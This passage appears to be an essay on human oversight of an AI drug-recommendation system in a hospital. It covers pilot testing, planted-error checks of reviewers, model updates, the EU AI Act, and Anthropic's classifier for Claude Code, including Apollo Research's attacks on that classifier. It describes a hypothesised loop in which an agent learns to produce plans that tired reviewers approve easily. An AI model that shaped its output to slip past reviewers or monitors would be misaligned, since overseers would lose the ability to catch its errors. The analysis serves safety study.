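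The hospital could reduce this problem by testing on consecutive patients from the wards that will use the system, so that staff can't pick the easy ones. It should also test extra patients with kidney disease and set a separate limit for them. After the launch, it needs to record which patients the system is used for and compare them with the patients in the pilot.

### Setting the threshold first and widening use in stages

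Before it sees any results, the hospital should decide what counts as a serious error, what failure rate it will accept and how many cases it will test. Otherwise, people who want the system may lower the standard to fit the record. They may also explain away a failure, for instance by saying that the developer has fixed the cause, and start counting again. If the true failure rate stays at 1%, a hospital that allows itself five attempts has a 51% chance of at least one run of 200 cases without a failure.

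The hospital can benefit from the system before it has collected all 3,000 cases. At first, pharmacists could choose each drug and dose as they do now, while the system makes recommendations that nobody sees until afterwards. Doctors could then see the recommendations, while a pharmacist still chooses independently for every patient. If the true failure rate is 1%, the hospital has a 99% chance of finding at least one serious error in the next 500 cases, while pharmacists are still protecting patients.

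The pharmacists must make their choices before they see the system's recommendation, or they may anchor on it and miss the error the hospital is looking for. The hospital should also test the system again for each new group of patients, because three thousand clean cases on adult wards would not justify using it for children.

### Measuring the reviewer together with the system

The hospital cares about errors that get past both the system and the doctor, so it can save a lot of testing by measuring the two together. The pilot gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the system's failure rate. If the doctor misses fewer than one error in 15, fewer than 0.1% of cases end in an uncaught error. To show with 95% confidence that her miss rate is that low, the hospital could plant 44 errors and see whether she catches them all. Combining the two 95% limits gives at least 90% confidence, so this is slightly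 weaker evidence than 3,000 clean cases, but it takes far less time.

Testing the doctor with planted errors works only if those errors are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange because the hospital hasn't seen any real ones yet. The doctor must also be as alert on an ordinary afternoon as during the test. The hospital could mix planted errors from old, anonymised cases into her normal work, and keep doing so after the launch.

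Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend such planted errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that an organisation respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easier to collect than catch rates but harder to interpret, since a reviewer may get faster because she has improved.

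Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use it to judge staff. Reviewers can also game it by rejecting every recommendation, so the hospital must also count the good ones they reject.

### When an update changes where the system fails

The hospital's measurements and the habits its doctors have learned apply to only one version of the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

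Suppose she has 1,000 patients. The old version made 50 mistakes, all on younger patients, and she caught them because she checked every prediction for that group. The new version makes 20 mistakes, all on elderly patients, whose predictions she accepts without checking. The system makes fewer mistakes, but the number that affect her decisions rises from 0 to 20.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI suggested an answer for each one. Workers could accept it, which earned 4 cents if the AI was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or get the correct answer another way and earn nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its answer would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when it was wrong, for example on blue squares.

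After 75 of the 150 objects, some workers got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. When the new version failed only on objects that the old one had also got wrong, workers earned more than those who kept the old version. When it made new kinds of mistakes, they earned less than those who kept the old version, because they had to relearn where it failed.

The size of the payments helps explain this. A worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents per object with the old version and 3.4 cents with the new one. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update would earn her only 15 cents more, while accepting a single wrong answer would cost her 16. Performance stabilised again after the disruption, so in a longer game workers would probably have earned more with the better version. But Marvin made frequent mistakes, and workers learned of them immediately. A doctor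 whose system fails once in 1,000 cases could take years to learn where a new version goes wrong.

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They measured it for models that predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, by training one version on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance every time. But compatibility was only 40% for one type of model predicting hospital deaths, and between 53% and 76% in the other five comparisons. A commercial update may well be less disruptive, since a model trained on 200 examples is crude and some of its correct answers were probably lucky.

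Developers can make updates more compatible by penalising new mistakes more heavily during training. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas achieving high compatibility could reduce it a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the penalty to each user, which makes sense because two doctors may have learned to trust the same system on different patients.

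A hospital that buys its system usually can't control the training, but it can save its test cases and rerun them on each new version. If the new version gets all 200 pilot cases right, the hospital can be fairly confident that the update broke fewer than 1.5% of the answers that used to be right. Testing against a 99.9% target takes more cases, so the hospital should save every case it has checked. It should also keep the old version until it has tested the new one, and tell doctors which kinds of cases have changed. An announcement that the system is now more accurate could make doctors check less while their expectations are out of date.

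### What the EU's AI Act requires

Many lawmakers want a person to oversee high-risk AI systems. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

Article 14 also names automation bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, particularly when the system, like the hospital's, gives people information or recommendations for their decisions.

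These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's system if it counts as a medical device. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

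The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It also softens the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because they can know about the bias and still miss the error. Training did not stop flawed recommendations from misleading the physicians in Pakistan. An awareness requirement is also hard to enforce, since an inspector can check whether the manual contains a warning but not whether a doctor has it in mind at the end of a shift. A requirement that reviewers catch a minimum share of realistic planted errors would be much easier to verify.

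*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a company that sells an AI system to a hospital doesn't decide how many recommendations each doctor reviews in an hour, or whether doctors get into trouble for delaying a discharge. Article 14 allows for measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out, but the provider may know little about conditions on the ward.

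### The case for human approval and Green's objection

A doctor may have information that the system lacks, such as that a patient can't swallow tablets. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers can't list every way an AI agent might fail before they release it, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. A person who can stop the system is useful even if she misses most individual errors. Suppose a faulty update makes 10% of the system's recommendations at a hospital dangerous. A doctor who catches 13.6% of errors would catch her first error after about 74 patients on average, or within three days if the hospital treats 10,000 patients a year. If she reports it and the hospital investigates, she may prevent hundreds of others.

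That is an argument for having someone who watches the system and can stop it. Article 14 generally requires this kind of oversight, but not human approval of every result. The exception is remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces). Two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control if it would be disproportionate.

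Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, according to the evidence he reviews, people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms, because agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for harm by pointing to the human overseer.

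Suppose the hospital's managers would reject a system with a 1% failure rate, but agree to use it because a doctor must approve every recommendation. If she catches 13.6% of the errors, 86 patients in 10,000 still get a dangerous recommendation. If one of them is injured, the managers can blame the doctor. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW research institute, similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

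Green's argument depends on what organisations would do without the rule. If the hospital would have used the system anyway, the doctor's approval prevents 14 errors and does no harm beyond taking up her time. His first point is also too sweeping for some tasks, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than beginners.

He proposes instead that a government agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan. The first step suits the hospital well, because the hospital would have to measure the doctor's catch rate before relying on it. The second is harder to apply to a hospital, though an ethics committee with patient members might do something similar.

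### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues worry that even a good reviewer will get worse. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about what is going on, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. A doctor who approves recommendations for a year without choosing any drugs herself may lose some of the knowledge that made her a good reviewer.

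AI agents make oversight harder because they do so much so quickly. The person approving an agent's actions has to follow its plan, the tools it uses and the files it changes, usually while trying to get her own work done. She also benefits when the work goes ahead, which gives her a reason not to look too closely. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend assigning oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. They also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before anyone reviews it, and having reviewers regularly do the task without AI.

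Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent, and tired users approve anything that sounds fluent, the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. Oversight of the agent would then get worse without anyone intending it. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't claim to have observed it. Developers could check for it by asking experts who have time to examine approved plans whether they are still as good as they used to be.

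One objection they consider is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it is still working. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. However, as agents improve, they also make fewer mistakes for people to catch. The evidence that people lose their skills is still thin, consisting largely of self-reports, short studies and before-and-after comparisons like the one with Polish endoscopists.

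### Automated checks

If people are poor at approving actions, a second AI system might do better. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code sends each action to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the company had shown to its testers.

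Anthropic's figures also show that the testers would have added little as a second check, because they mostly caught commands that the classifier caught too. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the hospital had an automated check this good, with a doctor as a second check, a 1% failure rate would fall to about 0.104%, slightly above its target.

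But the hospital can't assume its check would be as good, because a wrong dose may look just like a right one, whereas a command that deletes a database looks dangerous. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything. At Gusto, one of the companies using it, only about 10% of sessions have a blocked action. Still, the trade-off between catching dangerous actions and blocking safe ones matters as much for an automated reviewer as for a human one.

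Anthropic also gives some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may do so because their work is riskier. The harm ratings also came from a model. In a separate test, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

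Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although its own testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The advice is sensible because someone who reviews three important changes a week to a system she knows well may do much better than someone who approves 50 commands in an afternoon. But nobody has measured how many dangerous changes people catch when they review only the important ones.

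Suppose the hospital follows the same approach, and 80% of its serious errors involve 20% of its drugs. Reviewing all 10,000 recommendations for five minutes each would take 833 hours a year. In the same time, a doctor could spend 25 minutes on each recommendation for the risky drugs. She might catch far more of the errors involving those drugs, but even if she caught them all, the 20% of errors involving other drugs would still be missed. With a 1% failure rate, that is 20 errors in 10,000 patients, twice what the hospital can accept. It would need another check for the remaining drugs or a better system.

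### When caution costs more than it saves

The hospital has compared the system with a target of 99.9%, but its patients need to know how it compares with the care they would otherwise get. Suppose doctors and pharmacists currently make a serious error in 2% of cases. The 200 pilot cases had no failures, which rules out failure rates above about 1.5%. This is reasonable evidence that the system is safer than the current method, though far from enough to show 99.9% reliability.

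If the system's true failure rate is 1%, using it would prevent about 100 serious errors in 10,000 patients. A hospital that insists on 3,000 consecutive cases without a failure would almost certainly never use it, because the system would have practically no chance of meeting that requirement. Nobody would know which errors the system would have prevented, so patients harmed by the decision not to use it would be much harder to identify than patients harmed by the system. This difference may make managers too cautious.

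Ibrahim and colleagues describe using automation too little and too much as opposite failures. People may avoid a good system, and lose its benefits, because they overestimate their own ability, have seen it make mistakes or don't understand how it works. A reviewer who rejects too many good recommendations can cause the same loss.

Suppose a doctor catches 90% of the system's errors but also rejects 5% of its good recommendations, and every rejected case goes back to the current method. In 10,000 patients, she misses 10 errors and sends back 585 cases, and the current method makes a serious error in about 12 of those. The total of 22 errors is more than double the hospital's limit of 10, but about a ninth of the 200 that patients face now. That limit makes sense only if the hospital has some other way of meeting it.

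Pharmacists and nurses may catch many of today's errors before they reach a patient, so for a fair comparison the hospital should count the system's errors at the same point as the doctors' errors. Doctors' mistakes may also be more scattered, whereas a system that is wrong about one drug may be wrong for every patient who needs it. And if doctors stop choosing drugs themselves, their own error rate may rise above 2%, which would make them a less reliable fallback. The hospital could handle these problems by keeping the pharmacists' independent choices during the first stages, so that patients benefit from the system while the hospital collects the evidence it still lacks.
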